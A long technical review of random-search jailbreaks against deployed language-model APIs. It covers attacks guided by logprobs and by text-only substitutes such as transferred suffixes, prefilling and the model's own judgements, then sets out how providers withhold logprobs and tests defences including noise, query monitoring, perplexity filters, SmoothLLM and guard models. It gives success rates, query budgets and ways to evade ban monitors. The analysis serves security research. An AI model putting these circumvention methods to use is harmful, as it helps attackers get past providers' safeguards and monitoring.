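A test on a deployed API covers the whole service, including any filters the company has placed around the model. The 2024 results therefore show, as experiments on downloaded models can't, that an outsider could run the search through a real API with only 20 noisy logprobs per token. They don't show what it would have cost an ordinary attacker, because OpenAI had given the researchers credits through a programme for outside research, and the published round counts come from open models. Someone without such an arrangement would have had to pay for every query and might have lost the account.

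Anyone with a copy of Llama-2's weights can repeat an experiment on it, but only OpenAI has the weights for GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers named the exact version of each model they attacked, which helps others repeat the attack only while the company still offers that version. Once the company withdraws it, nobody outside can rerun the search, try the missing comparison with a repeated template, or check how much the noise mattered. Others can still give the published logs and successful answers to a new judge.

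A provider can remove a setting while keeping the model available. For this reason, attacks based on logit bias would have failed on OpenAI's API after 3 March 2024, even though GPT-3.5 Turbo had not become better at refusing. A new filter could also make attacks fail, and outsiders may be unable to tell which part of the service changed.

The attack depends on a prompt template that suits the model, so testing a newer model with an old template can understate its vulnerability. On GPT-4o, the template that researchers had used on GPT-4 Turbo produced almost no successes, even with random search. With a new template, they succeeded on all 50 requests. A low success rate on a later model is therefore weak evidence of resistance unless the attackers also adapted the prompt. The same caution applies to results on GPT-4.1 mini, on which researchers reran the logprob method in 2025.

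## Tests on deployed APIs that return only text

An attacker without logprobs may be able to guide the search with another signal or skip the search entirely. The clearest evidence comes from tests on Anthropic's Claude models, whose API returned only text.

### Suffixes transferred from GPT-4

Andriushchenko and colleagues couldn't search on Claude directly, so they took a suffix they had optimised on GPT-4 using its logprobs and sent it to seven Claude models inside their usual template. An attacker learns much less from a transfer attack like this than from a search. Suppose a suffix raises the probability of "Sure" from 0.01% to 50% on one company's model. If a second company's text-only model still refuses, the attacker can't tell whether the suffix raised "Sure" to 5% there or had no effect, and can only send it again or try a different one.

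The researchers sent each prompt up to 100 times at a temperature of one and counted a request as successful if any answer passed the GPT-4 judge. The table shows the results with the template's rules in the system message. The paper describes the first column's prompts only as the hand-written prompt, which implies that they had no suffix.

| Model | Template alone, one attempt | With suffix, one attempt | With suffix, up to 100 attempts |
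|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 70% | 40% | 54% |
| Claude 2.0 | 92% | 90% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 68% | 98% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 70% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 96% | 96% |

The first two columns show that the suffix added nothing on Claude 2.0, where the template worked on 46 of the 50 requests without it and on 45 with it. On Claude Instant 1.2, the suffix made the attack worse, and even 100 attempts with it were less successful than one attempt without it. However, the figures in the last column, which the paper emphasises, make the suffix look as useful on Claude 2.0 as on Claude 3 Sonnet.

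The suffix raised the success rate at one attempt from 0% to 68% on Claude 3 Haiku and from 2% to 70% on Claude 3 Sonnet, and it doubled the rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The token probabilities that OpenAI returned therefore helped outsiders jailbreak these three Anthropic models, which Anthropic could not prevent by withholding its own logprobs.

It is less clear that the attack needed GPT-4 in particular. A suffix found on an open model would have been easier to get. Earlier suffixes from open models had rarely worked on Claude, but those attacks didn't use this template. The paper reports no test of the template with a suffix from an open model.

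The layout of the prompt also had a large effect. Without a suffix, the template's success rate on Claude 2.0 was 92% when the prompt was divided, but 6% when the researchers put the whole template in the user's message. With the suffix, Claude 3 Sonnet complied more often with the single message (86%) than with the divided prompt (70%). An attacker can find the better layout without logprobs by trying both and reading the answers.

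### What repeated attempts can replace

Sending the same prompt many times is the simplest substitute for a search. On Claude 2.0, with the suffix and the whole template in one message, it succeeded on 2% of requests after one attempt, 12% after ten and 48% after 100. If every request had the same 2% chance on each attempt, the rate would have been 18% after ten attempts and 87% after 100. The actual rates were lower because repetition helps little with the hardest requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 48 of the 50 requests on the first attempt, and 99 more attempts didn't raise that number.

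On Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus, the transfer attack failed on all 50 requests, even with 100 attempts at each. This is strong evidence that the suffix didn't work on these models, but we can infer little from it about what a search would have found. Random search had broken Llama-3-8B completely after the template alone failed, but outsiders couldn't run the same test on Claude 3 Opus.

An earlier attack based on the psychology of persuasion had a reported success rate of 68% on Claude 2.1, though with different requests. The 0% rate therefore does not mean that the model resisted text-only attacks in general.

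Prefilling made the search unnecessary, and the researchers reported that it succeeded on every request for all the Claude models they tested. The result for Claude 2.1 is an overestimate, because GPT-4 gave a perfect score to some answers that only repeated the template's outline without filling it in.

Anthropic has since stopped supporting prefilling on at least some models, including Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. Anthropic's API reference says that a prefilled request to a model without the feature returns an error.

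The 2024 tests are now hard to repeat because Anthropic retired Claude 2.0, Claude 2.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and all three Claude 3 models between July 2025 and April 2026. Researchers can still apply for access to Claude 3 Opus, so they could try a newer text-only attack on the model that withstood the transferred suffix.

### The model's own answers as a score

A transferred suffix is fixed, so the attacker can't adapt it to the target. In *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) kept the random search but replaced the logprob with a written judgement from the target model. They tested this in October 2025 on the same 50 AdvBench requests, with at most 200 queries per request. They also reran the 2024 logprob method on the models that allowed it, and used the 2024 templates for both methods.

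| Model | Before the search | Search with logprobs | Search with text answers | Average queries with text answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 100% | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 15.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | not possible | 100% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | not possible | 40% | 79.3 |

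The paper's text states that the method succeeded at least 98% of the time on all models, but the success rate for Claude Sonnet 4 was 40%. The statement also omits GPT-4o mini, which consistently refused to give the judgements during jailbreak attempts, so the search had no judgements to guide it.

The method using text answers and the one using logprobs each reached a 100% success rate on three of the four models that allowed both. The paper gives no query counts for the logprob method in these tests, so the results don't show which method needed fewer queries.

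GPT-4.1 mini is the surprising case, because the attack did much better without logprobs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pushing the model directly towards an affirmative opening may trigger its defences, whereas asking for a judgement looks harmless. They didn't test this explanation, and there are others. The 2024 templates predate GPT-4.1 mini, "Sure" may be a poor target for it, and rounding of the logprobs may have hidden small improvements. If the limit of 200 queries applied to both methods, the logprob search also had only a fiftieth of the rounds it was allowed in 2024. The 56% is therefore weak evidence that logprobs are a worse signal in general.

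### How much the search contributed

The attack needed very few queries, so it may have done little searching. At the starting rates in the table, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed on 81% of requests to GPT-4.1 mini, and at least one of six on 99% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo. Real repeated attempts help less than this, but much of the improvement on the two OpenAI models could have come from trying several suffixes.

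Repetition explains the results on Claude Sonnet 3.5 less well. The template failed on all 50 requests, which makes a success rate above about 6% per attempt unlikely. At 6%, 13 attempts would succeed on only about 55% of requests, but the method succeeded on all of them, so the suffixes must have made a difference. The experiment can't show whether the model's judgements helped to choose the suffixes, because the paper reports no control in which the search accepted changes at random.

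The best evidence that the judgements are informative comes from another task. The researchers slightly changed the pixels of a picture to stop an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, from recognising what was in it. They could compare the model's verbal answers with its real scores. When asked for a confidence rating, the model nearly always gave one of three values, which was too coarse for a search. It did better at comparing two versions of a picture. It wrongly chose the new version only when the two were nearly equal, but it often missed a real improvement, which slows the search without misdirecting it. Zhang and colleagues report no such check for jailbreaks, although they could have used the weights of the Llama models to run one.

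The published average of 79.3 queries for Claude Sonnet 4 apparently covers only the successful attacks. The attack failed on 30 of the 50 requests, and if each failure used all 200 queries, the average over all requests would have been at least 120. Including the failures raises the figure to about 380 queries per successful jailbreak, still far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of answers an attacker might need to estimate a rare token's probability by sampling.

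The template mattered here too. When the researchers started from a random suffix without the template, the success rate on Claude Sonnet 3.5 fell from 100% to 78%, and the average number of queries rose from 12.5 to 27.9. On Llama-3.1-70B, the rate stayed at 100% with an average of 16.6 queries, far fewer than the tens of thousands of evaluations that RAILS, which also works without a template, needed on the smaller Llama-3-8B.

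Lenient judging may explain part of that difference. The 2024 study counted only answers that GPT-4 gave a perfect score, while the 2025 study used two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o mini, to decide whether an answer contained harmful content. On the same 50 requests, GPT-4 Turbo started at 28% in the first study and 54% in the second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate was instead lower in the second study, at 0% compared with 48%, but Anthropic had released two versions under that name and the studies may have tested different ones. The rates can therefore be compared within the 2025 table but not between the two papers.

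### Where text answers are a poor substitute

The researchers also used the picture experiments to measure what the attacker loses without logprobs. They took 57 photographs that every model recognised correctly, allowed up to 1,000 queries for each, and counted an attack as successful if the model no longer reported the object in the picture.

| Model | Search with text answers | Search with logprobs |
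|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.0% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4% | 82.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 26.3% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | 28.1% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 87.7% |

Logprobs were much more useful on five of the six models, and it is unclear why Llama-3.2-90B-Vision was the exception. The smallest Qwen model chose the first picture even when the researchers swapped the order, so its answers contained almost no information.

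A third task, prompt injection, gave results closer to those for jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in a document that the model is processing for someone else. Text answers and logprobs differed by one test case out of 56 on both GPT-4o (75.0% for text, 76.8% for logprobs) and GPT-4o mini (87.5% for text, 85.7% for logprobs). On Llama-3.1-70B, text answers did better, with 75.0% against 61.4%.

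The difference may arise because the picture attack needs many small improvements, and a verbal comparison misses many of them. The jailbreaks started from a strong template and usually finished within a few dozen queries, so a rough signal was enough. If this explanation is right, hiding logprobs should protect more against attacks that start far from success, including attacks on models that no longer respond to any known template.

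GPT-4o mini gave usable answers about pictures and prompt injections but not about jailbreak prompts, so it refused because the requests had harmful content, not because it couldn't make comparisons. A developer could presumably train other models to refuse in the same way. Zhang and colleagues propose this as a defence, along with detecting long runs of similar queries, but warn that such refusals could also hinder people who have good reasons to ask a model how confident it is.

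The researchers also conclude that more capable models are easier to attack with this method because they make better comparisons. The Qwen results fit this, with the success rate rising from 5.3% to 47.4% as the models get larger, but the Claude results don't. Claude Sonnet 4 was much harder to jailbreak than the older Claude Sonnet 3.5, and on the pictures the attack worked 45.6% of the time on Claude Haiku 3.5 but only 26.3% on the larger Claude Opus 4. A more capable model may give a better signal but also have had better safety training, which can outweigh the better signal.

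### Two attacks from 2026

Two later studies found other ways to get useful signals from text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs* that sampled text can replace the missing probabilities if the API allows repeated sampling and prefilling. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) attacked the separate classifiers that guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They needed to know only whether each query had triggered a flag, but they made at least 660,000 queries against each system, using accounts exempt from bans.

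### Does hiding logprobs stop the attack or redirect it?

Hiding logprobs stops random search in the literal sense, since the 2024 procedure can't run without them. Some results suggest that losing logprobs also matters in practice. The transferred suffix never worked on Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus, and GPT-4o mini did not provide the verbal substitute. Attacks that used pictures usually did far better with logprobs. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap on Qwen3-32B, where the average harmfulness rating was 3.03 with reconstructed probabilities and 4.06 with the real ones.

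For jailbreaks, there is stronger evidence for the other reading, that attackers simply switch to a different signal. Claude 2.0 complied with the template alone. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet mostly resisted the template but not a suffix found using logprobs from another company's model. Claude 3 Opus resisted that suffix but not prefilling. In the 2025 tests, Claude Sonnet 3.5 initially refused every request, then complied with all of them after a search that used only its text. Researchers compared the two signals directly on four models, and losing the logprobs did not lower the jailbreak success rate on any of them.

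The classifier attack supports this reading only indirectly. It shows that a yes-or-no signal can be enough to get past a filter, but the researchers used a jailbreak found by hand to overcome the models' own refusals. Moving to a poorer signal can also make an attack harder to sustain, because this one triggered so many flags that an ordinary account would probably have been banned.

The substitutes are also less dependable than logprobs. A transferred suffix works only if the two models respond to it similarly, and a provider can remove prefilling or train a model not to give the judgements. The attack by Wang and colleagues also needs prefilling, so it wouldn't work on Claude Opus 4.6. Hiding logprobs protects a model little if the substitutes remain available, but may protect it much more if the provider blocks them too. The 40% success rate on Claude Sonnet 4 is consistent with this,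 but it could also reflect better refusal training or the limit of 200 queries.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of hiding logprobs on a model that is hard to jailbreak. Nobody outside Anthropic could measure how well the search would have done on the Claude models with logprobs. On the models that did return logprobs, the template was often so effective, or the search so short, that almost any signal would have been enough. A better test would use a deployed model that returns logprobs and refuses every request placed in the template. It would compare a search guided by logprobs, a search guided by text answers and a search that accepts changes at random, using the same number of queries and the same judge for each.

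## What providers' APIs have returned, from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI and Google began returning logprobs for leading models between 2023 and 2025, then withheld them for many later models. Anthropic doesn't offer them. The table shows what each provider has returned over time.

| Provider | Date | Models | Logprobs returned | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | From December 2023 | Chat models, up to GPT-4.1 | Up to 5 alternatives per token, later 20 | Official guide, published tests |
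| OpenAI | From September 2024 | Reasoning models, from o1-preview to GPT-5 | None | Users' reports, API error message |
| OpenAI | Early 2026 | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, reasoning off | Chosen token, plus 1 to 20 alternatives depending on model and test | Users' tests |
| OpenAI | 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | Official guide |
| OpenAI | 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | None with reasoning on; apparently some with it off | Official guide |
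| Google | July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 on Vertex AI | Up to 20 alternatives | Official announcement |
| Google | October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 on the Gemini API | None | Users' reports |
| Google | Early 2026 | Gemini 3 and 3.1 on Vertex AI | None | Users' reports |
| Google | August 2026 | All Gemini 3 models | None | Forum reply |
| Google | From October 2026 | Gemini 4 | Unclear | Feature list only |
| Anthropic | 2024 to 2026 | Claude | None | Published tests, official documentation |
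| Hosts of open-weight models | 2026 | Gemma 4, for example | Yes, at some hosts | Hosts' documentation |

Official documentation shows what a company claims to support but seldom gives reasons, and a real request can still fail. A forum post shows only that one account sent a particular request and got a particular reply. Unless the error message explains the failure, an outsider can't tell whether it came from a policy, a fault or a mistake in the request.

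### OpenAI

In December 2023, OpenAI's API returned at most five alternatives per token. The limit had risen to 20 by the time of the 2024 attacks. A user in *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, gives the same maximum for Chat Completions, the company's older interface, and adds that the API sometimes leaves logprobs out, such as when the model calls a function. OpenAI's newer interface, the Responses API, had no logprobs setting at first, as a developer complained in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*. OpenAI later added one, and another user in the same thread confirmed that a request for 20 logprobs worked on GPT-4.1 nano.

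The larger change came with reasoning models, which write out hidden working before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. According to a reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, no OpenAI reasoning model since then has had logprobs. An error message that a user copied into *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* is better evidence. It reads "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", and OpenAI wrote it, so the restriction is deliberate rather than a fault. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, confirms that reasoning models don't accept all the settings that other chat models do. Its sample replies from o1 and GPT-5 contain an empty logprobs field, but this isn't evidence either way because the sample requests didn't ask for logprobs.

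GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a reasoning model, so developers who upgraded from GPT-4o lost access to logprobs. According to the reply about GPT-5, GPT-5-chat, a variant that doesn't reason, didn't return them either. If that is right, reasoning can't fully explain why logprobs were unavailable.

Logprobs became partly available again with the next models, which let developers switch reasoning off. In early 2026, a user in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested four of these models with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned only one, and requests for two or more produced a server error. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 had started returning 20, but that requests for 20 still failed on GPT-5.4 mini, dated 17 March 2026.

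These failures look more like faults than policy. OpenAI has separate error messages for users who lack permission and for models that don't support logprobs, and the server error was neither. The tests also show that a request with only one of the two required settings succeeded but returned no logprobs, which a user could mistake for the withdrawal of logprobs.

Random search depends heavily on how many alternatives the API returns. With 20, an attacker would see as much as in 2024, but with one, the attacker would usually see only the most likely token. For the limerick model, that would be "Sorry" at 98%, and the attacker couldn't tell how much of the other 2% belonged to "Sure".

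According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the logprob settings from their requests unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so they don't return logprobs under any documented setting. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists only efforts from low to max for that model. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer "none", which implies that they can return logprobs, but OpenAI doesn't say how many. The tests on GPT-5.2 and its successors are a reason to check that these models return logprobs before relying on them.

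Logprobs would be a worse guide for the search on a reasoning model even if the API returned them. The model first writes some reasoning z, which differs from one query to the next, and the probability of the target token is an average over all the reasoning it might write:

$$p(y^{*}\mid x,s)=\sum_{z}p(z\mid x,s)\,p(y^{*}\mid x,s,z)$$

Each query returns the logprob of "Sure" after one sampled chain of reasoning, z. Suppose the limerick model's reasoning ends in a decision to comply once in 100 times, and that "Sure" has a probability of 0.9 after that decision and 0.00001 otherwise. The average probability is about 0.009, but 99 queries in 100 return a logprob of −11.5. A suffix that doubled the share of compliant reasoning would leave nearly all the returned logprobs unchanged. The attacker would again have to estimate that share by sampling, and by the earlier calculation would need about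 1,800 answers per suffix to notice a doubling from 1%.

OpenAI is also retiring the models on which researchers ran the search. Its reference page for the older interface, *Create chat completion*, lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, the version that Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, which Zhang, Ding and colleagues tested in 2025, are due to shut down on 14 January 2027.

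### Google

Google's early support for logprobs was unreliable. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, one developer reached a daily limit after three requests, and another got an error from four late-2024 models because they didn't support logprobs.

On 16 July 2025, Google officially introduced logprobs on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) shows developers how to get the logprob of each chosen token and of up to 20 alternatives, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the example.

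Three months later, Gemini 2.5 stopped returning logprobs on the Gemini API, Google's other interface for developers. From about 24 October 2025, several users in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* reported the same error from code that had worked the day before, and they found no announcement. The number of identical reports within a few days makes a deliberate change much more likely than a mistake by the users. Gemini 2.0 Flash still returned logprobs, and one user got them from Gemini 2.5 Pro by switching to Vertex AI. Another user, who had relied on the feature for almost a year, said it had been available only intermittently across the two interfaces.

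Vertex AI followed in early 2026. The first post in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had stopped returning logprobs that day. The change came between 19 February 2026, when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and April, by which time the thread existed. A second user reported the same problem, and a later update reports that Gemini 2.5 had stopped returning logprobs too.

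Google's documentation changed at about the same time. In December 2025, its *Content generation parameters* still had a section on how to request between one and 20 logprobs. By July 2026, Google had removed that section but kept the ones around it.

In August 2026, J_Kvt, a user on Google's forum, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether the missing logprobs were a bug or a decision, and whether they would return. The clearest statement came in the reply, apparently from Google staff, that the API was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". The reply gave no reason and didn't mention future models.

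It is less certain whether Gemini 2.5 returns logprobs. J_Kvt wrote that Gemini 2.5 Flash still did, which contradicts the report from earlier in the year. Google may have restored them, or access may differ between accounts. Since 18 September 2026, Google has limited the 2.5 models on the Gemini API to people who had already used them, so new users can't check there. The Gemini API changelog has no entry on logprobs from mid-December 2025 to the end of October 2026, though Google did announce there in July 2026 that it was phasing out the temperature and top-p settings.

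Google also has a newer interface, the Interactions API, which has replaced the older one in its documentation, according to The Decoder's *Google makes Interactions API the default interface for Gemini models and agents*. A developer who tried to move to it found no fields for logprobs, as reported in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*. OpenAI's Responses API also lacked logprobs at first but later added them, so their absence from a new interface is weak evidence that Google has decided to leave them out permanently.

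It is unclear whether Gemini 4 models return logprobs. Google released the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, on 13 October 2026, after the forum reply about the 3.X models. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list function calling and code execution among the features another model, Gemini 4 Neon, supports. They don't list logprobs, but such lists don't cover every setting. Anyone with an account could check with one request.

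### Anthropic

Anthropic lets developers reach Claude with software written for OpenAI's API. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists both logprob settings as "Ignored" and the logprobs field in the reply as "Always empty". Anthropic directs developers to its own API for some other features that this route lacks, such as prompt caching, but not for logprobs. Researchers who attacked Claude in 2024 and 2025 likewise had only text to work with.

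Anthropic has also limited how users can sample text. From Claude 4.7 on, the API returns an error for temperatures below 1 and for any top-p threshold other than the default of 0.99, and it treats temperatures above 1 as 1. An attacker who estimates probabilities by sampling therefore has to use the default settings. At a top-p of 0.99, if the first token of a refusal has a probability above 99%, the API never samples any other token in that position, so the attacker can't see the alternatives.

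Current Claude models don't accept prefilled answers either. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude’s response* still recommended prefilling to control an answer's format, though it didn't work with extended thinking, Anthropic's name for written reasoning. In April 2026, the software company Agno changed its product because Claude 4.6 and later models no longer supported prefilling, according to its *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM*. In October, Anthropic warned that prefilled requests written for Claude Haiku 4.5 could fail on Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that prefilled requests return an error on Claude Fable 5.2, launched on 9 November 2026, and advises developers to put instructions in the system message instead.

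The attacks from 2024 and 2026 that rely on prefilling would therefore fail on these models at the first step.

### Hosts of open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compute all its probabilities, so a host that returns logprobs reveals nothing secret. Google withholds logprobs for Gemini 3 but publishes the weights of its Gemma models. EmpirioLabs hosts a Gemma 4 model and lists logprobs among the model's features (*gemma 4 26b a4b*).

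OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Its *OpenResponsesLogProbs* describes a field for each token's logprob in the software that developers use to reach the service. The field's existence doesn't show which models provide logprobs, because OpenRouter can pass on only what the company running each model returns.

Random search therefore remains available against open models, and an attacker can still try the resulting suffixes on closed ones.

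### Why providers withhold logprobs

In early 2024, OpenAI and Google restricted the use of logit bias together with logprobs to protect model weights, the only documented reason for providers' restrictions. That reason explains only the limit on combining the two, since OpenAI continued to return 20 logprobs per token.

The providers gave no reason for the later changes. Google's forum reply shows that the withdrawal was intentional but doesn't explain why. OpenAI's error message and its GPT-6 guide give the rule for reasoning models without explaining it, and Anthropic's documentation doesn't explain the absence of logprobs or the end of prefilling.

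Providers that return only text may be trying to prevent model copying and other leaks. Morris, Zhao and colleagues recovered hidden prompts from a model's probabilities, and Zhang, Rando and colleagues used 20 logprobs to work out a model's number format.

OpenAI's rule may also have more to do with how reasoning models work than with security. It removes temperature and top-p along with logprobs whenever reasoning is on, though those two settings reveal no probabilities. Once the hidden reasoning has reached an answer, the answer's tokens may all be close to certain, which would make their logprobs less useful to developers. This wouldn't explain why GPT-5-chat had no logprobs.

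There is little evidence that OpenAI or Google restricted logprobs to stop random-search jailbreaks. Andriushchenko and colleagues published their jailbreak in 2024, but OpenAI still returned logprobs for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, and Google introduced them on Vertex AI in July 2025. Either company could have changed its mind later, particularly since *JULI* used logprobs to attack two Gemini 2.5 models, but nothing on record connects that attack to Google's withdrawal of logprobs.

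Users have guessed at OpenAI's reasons. One in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* believes that OpenAI was already altering its logprobs to hide information about special tokens, and then gave up on the feature. Another, in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, calls the logprobs flaky and quantized, meaning rounded to coarse steps. Published measurements of noise and 16-bit rounding support the second user's description, but neither user had inside knowledge.

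### What legitimate users lose

Most of the people who complained about the withdrawals were using logprobs to judge how much to trust an answer. The developer who started the GPT-5 thread had used them as a confidence score for answers based on retrieved documents and had to remove the score after moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini. The user who reported the 2026 change on Vertex AI was running a classifier that requested five logprobs per token.

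In Dong's example of such a classifier, a model labels a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant as positive, negative or neutral. It gives "Neutral" a logprob of −0.0214 (97.9%) and the runner-up, "Positive", −4.8219 (0.8%). "Neutral" is about 120 times as likely, so the software can accept it. If the two were close, the software could send the sentence to a person. A developer can also set a minimum probability, such as 90%, and have the software reject any answer below it.

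Without logprobs, the developer can ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. If an answer's true probability is 90%, estimating it to within three percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 385 queries, whereas one was enough with logprobs. Asking the model to rate its own confidence takes fewer queries, but the ratings may be too coarse, as Zhang, Ding and colleagues found with an open model.

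Dong's other examples are harder to replace. An autocomplete tool can use the list of likely tokens from a single query to suggest several next words. A developer can also average the logprobs of an answer to check whether the software found the right documents. In Dong's test, the average was highest when the software had found them. But the average measures only the probability the model assigned to its own words, so a confidently wrong answer can also score well.

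The cheap test for unannounced model changes by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues needs logprobs, so researchers can't use it on models whose APIs don't return them. Safety researchers without special access also can't run the 2024 search on GPT-6 Astra, any Gemini 3 model or Claude, so they can't find out whether better refusal training would now withstand it.

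## Experiments on defences against suffix search

Withholding logprobs removes the signal that guides a random search. A provider can instead return logprobs in a less useful form, look for accounts running a search, or block the prompts and answers that a search produces. Several of these measures inconvenience ordinary developers less than losing logprobs does, and a provider can combine them.

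### Blurring the scores

One option is to add random noise to the logprobs. An attacker can average it out by repeating each query, as with the noise already present in OpenAI's logprobs. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the number of readings per suffix needed to detect a doubling in the probability of "Sure", with the same error rates as in the earlier sampling calculations, is

$$n\approx\frac{2\sigma^2(1.645+0.842)^2}{(\ln 2)^2}\approx 26\sigma^2$$

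When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the attacker needs about 26 readings per suffix, so a search of 200 rounds takes about 5,000 queries. This slows the attack, but estimating a rare token's probability from sampled answers would take far more queries.

The same noise would ruin logprobs for most developers. A developer whose software accepts only answers with a probability above 90% has to tell a logprob of −0.02 from one of −0.11, and can't do so from a single reading with this much noise. The attacker can afford to average repeated queries because the search is a one-off, but the developer would have to pay for the extra queries on every request.

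Rounding has a similar drawback. If the API rounded logprobs to whole numbers, doubling the probability of "Sure" would change the reported value about 69% of the time, and a 10% rise would change it about 10% of the time. The search would miss most small improvements but could still progress through large ones. A developer would see a logprob of 0 for any probability between 61% and 100%.

Returning logprobs only for tokens with a probability above 1% would do less harm, because developers could still see the most likely answers. The search would get no score until "Sure" passed 1%. But a good template or a warm start can put "Sure" above this cut-off from the beginning, and the search would then work as before.

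### Catching the search in progress

A random search is conspicuous because it changes only a few tokens in each round. If four tokens change in a 500-token prompt, 99% of the text matches the previous query. A provider can compare each query with the account's recent ones and look for long runs of near-copies, as Zhang, Ding and colleagues proposed. Ordinary software also sends the same instructions thousands of times, but usually with a different document or question, whereas a search keeps the same request and changes only the suffix.

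Rate limits and bans make long searches harder. Suppose a monitor has an independent 0.1% chance of catching each query and the provider bans the account as soon as one is caught. A search of 200 queries would escape detection 82% of the time, and one of 4,000 queries only 2%. An attacker who needed 200,000 sampled answers would have practically no chance of finishing on one account. A limit of 1,000 queries a day would let the 200-query search finish on the first day but spread the 200,000 answers over more than six months.

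These measures therefore work better when the provider also hides logprobs, because an attacker without the scores may need many more queries. The increase depends on the attack. Kaneko and Baldwin measured only a tenfold increase, and the search that used the model's own written judgements averaged between 5 and 80 queries, depending on the model tested. At 80 queries, that search would escape the same monitor 92% of the time.

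A provider can't ban every account that triggers a flag. If a monitor wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless queries, a business that sends 100,000 a day would get one false flag a day on average. A real monitor would need to combine several flags, which lets an attacker send more queries before being banned. An attacker can also open more accounts.

### Filters, random edits and guard models

Some defences examine or alter each prompt by itself, without keeping a record of the account. The oldest of these is a filter for improbable text. The provider runs a language model over the prompt and computes its perplexity,

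$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

where x₁ to xₙ are the prompt's tokens. Perplexity is low for ordinary prose and high for a string of unrelated tokens, so the filter rejects prompts above a threshold.

Another defence, SmoothLLM, randomly changes characters in several copies of the prompt and combines the model's answers to them. A request is usually still understandable with a few typing errors, but a suffix that depends on exact tokens may stop working. If the defence changes each character with 10% probability, a 100-character suffix stays intact in about one in 38,000 copies.

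Du and colleagues tested these and other defences against the 2024 random-search attack, using 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench collection. The table lists the attack's success rates and the average delay each defence added across all the attacks in the study. Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner are guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. Gradient Cuff is a detector that estimates how sharply the model's tendency to refuse changes with small changes to a prompt. Snare, in the last row, is the researchers' own defence.

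| Defence | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Vicuna-13B | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 85% | 77% | – |
| Perplexity filter | 94% | 85% | 77% | 0.09 s |
| SmoothLLM | 80% | 3% | 69% | 38.8 s |
| Gradient Cuff | 92% | 0% | 1% | 34.4 s |
| Llama Guard, reading the request | 37% | 52% | 32% | 0.4 s |
| Llama Guard, after the answer | 45% | 24% | 39% | 0.4 s |
| WildGuard, reading the request | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.3 s |
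| WildGuard, after the answer | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2.2 s |
| GuardReasoner, reading the request | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.4 s |
| Snare (untraced jailbreaks only) | 5% | 0% | 0% | about 0 s |

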